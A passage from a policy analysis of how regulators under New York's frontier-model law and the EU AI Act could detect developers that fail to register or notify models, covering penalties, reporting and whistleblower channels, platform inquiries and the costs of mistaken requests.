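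The fine would come to 365,000 dollars a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Even the 1 million dollar penalty is under 1 per cent of the cost of chip time for a run at New York's threshold, which is 120 million dollars by the lowest estimate. The ban on developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement could hurt a company much more, but it is unknown how New York would enforce it.

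Well-known laboratories should be easy to check. Large companies from other industries are harder. The 500 million dollar revenue condition counts revenue from any source, so a large bank or insurer with a frontier model would qualify, but its accounts might not mention the model.

The law gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Members of the public can report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, but a missing registration is not an incident. New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by 55 million dollars, which will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, but there will be nothing to review for companies that have not published one.

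### Who can report what

The AI Office has set up three reporting channels. Only one is clearly suitable for reporting a missing notification, and most outsiders can't use it.

| EU channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Does it cover a missing notification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Anyone | No | No, it covers AI systems and not the rules for models |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build a product on somebody else's model | No | Not directly |
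| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about AI systems and excludes those about Articles 53 to 55. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Neither covers the duty to notify, which is in Article 52, although Article 89 gives downstream companies the right to complain about any infringement of the Act. A company could use the second channel to complain that its supplier had neglected the duties for systemic-risk models in Article 55, and the AI Office would then have to consider whether the model was in that class.

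The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports of any violation, in any EU language, with supporting documents. Its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. The tool opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, the date announced in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

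Insiders can report details that public signals lack. An engineer who has seen the training logs can give the compute to within a few per cent and knows whether an internal model is finished. Including shareholders is also useful, because investors in a secretive start-up may have used a model that the public has not heard of, though they would be reporting on their own investment.

Whether an insider reports an undeclared model depends partly on how many people know about it. If each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent with 500 people and 26 per cent with 30. In practice people influence each other, and many may not know that the company owed a notification or failed to send it. Whistleblowers are most useful at large laboratories because more people there are likely to know, but outsiders already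 watch those laboratories closely.

People with no connection to the developer have no dedicated channel for reporting a lead. Someone who has worked out from token counts that a codenamed model belongs to a large family can write to the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel, or publish the analysis and hope they read it. The panel may use information it gathers itself, so a published analysis could end up in an alert.

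### Asking the platforms

A regulator's quickest way to find the developer of an anonymous model would be to ask the platform that offers it. OpenRouter and Arena must each have a contact for every codenamed model they carry, though the contact could be an intermediary such as a hosting company. The platforms have no obvious reason to know the model's training compute or whether the developer notified anyone.

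The Commission can ask a platform for a developer's name, but Article 91 doesn't oblige the platform to answer. That article covers providers of general-purpose models, and a platform that passes on other companies' models is not their provider. New York's law also puts its duties on developers. A platform could cooperate voluntarily, unless its contract with the developer forbids it.

A formal procedure would often be too slow, because most developers of codenamed models identify themselves within two weeks. It would matter for a case like Big Pickle, which was still anonymous after nine months. If the service that offers the model declined to name the developer, the AI Office could send requests to the companies most likely to have built it, based on the technical evidence. Each company would have to answer truthfully, so the Office could find the developer by elimination if it was among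 them.

### What a wrong question costs

Most leads from public signals would be wrong, so an authority that followed them up would mostly question innocent companies. This can still be justified because a question burdens a company much less than an accusation does. DeepSeek could have answered a letter about Hunter Alpha with one sentence. A provider close to the threshold should already have an estimate of its training compute, and sending it to the Commission takes little effort.

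The effort this takes depends on the length of the letter. Mätzler found the August request less simple than its title suggested. An open-source developer below the threshold may have no paperwork ready, because the Act exempts it from some documentation. A mistake in the reply can itself lead to a fine, so even an honest company will want a lawyer to check the reply.

In the earlier invented example, two of 200 developers hide a model. If each request takes the AI Office three working days and the recipient 20, asking 11 developers flagged by a signal, one of them correctly, would take the Office 33 days and the companies 220, and would find one of the two hidden models. Asking all 200 developers would take the Office 600 days, about three and a half weeks for its whole compliance team, and the companies 4,000. It would find both models if everybody told the truth.

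A short letter with one question about compute would greatly reduce the companies' share of that cost. The Commission would still need to justify sending it to everyone, because Article 91 covers only information necessary for assessing compliance. In the August round, the AI Office wrote to dozens of companies at once, but most of them seem to have had a visible gap in their published documents.

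Publicity is the greater harm to a company that has done nothing wrong. Customers and investors may not distinguish a request for information from an investigation, and requests don't always stay confidential. The Commission named no recipients in August, but by October the press was reporting its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A regulator can limit the damage by asking privately and putting the same question to several plausible developers. An outsider can help by sending the evidence to the AI Office before publishing a company's name, and by stating how likely the identification is to be wrong.
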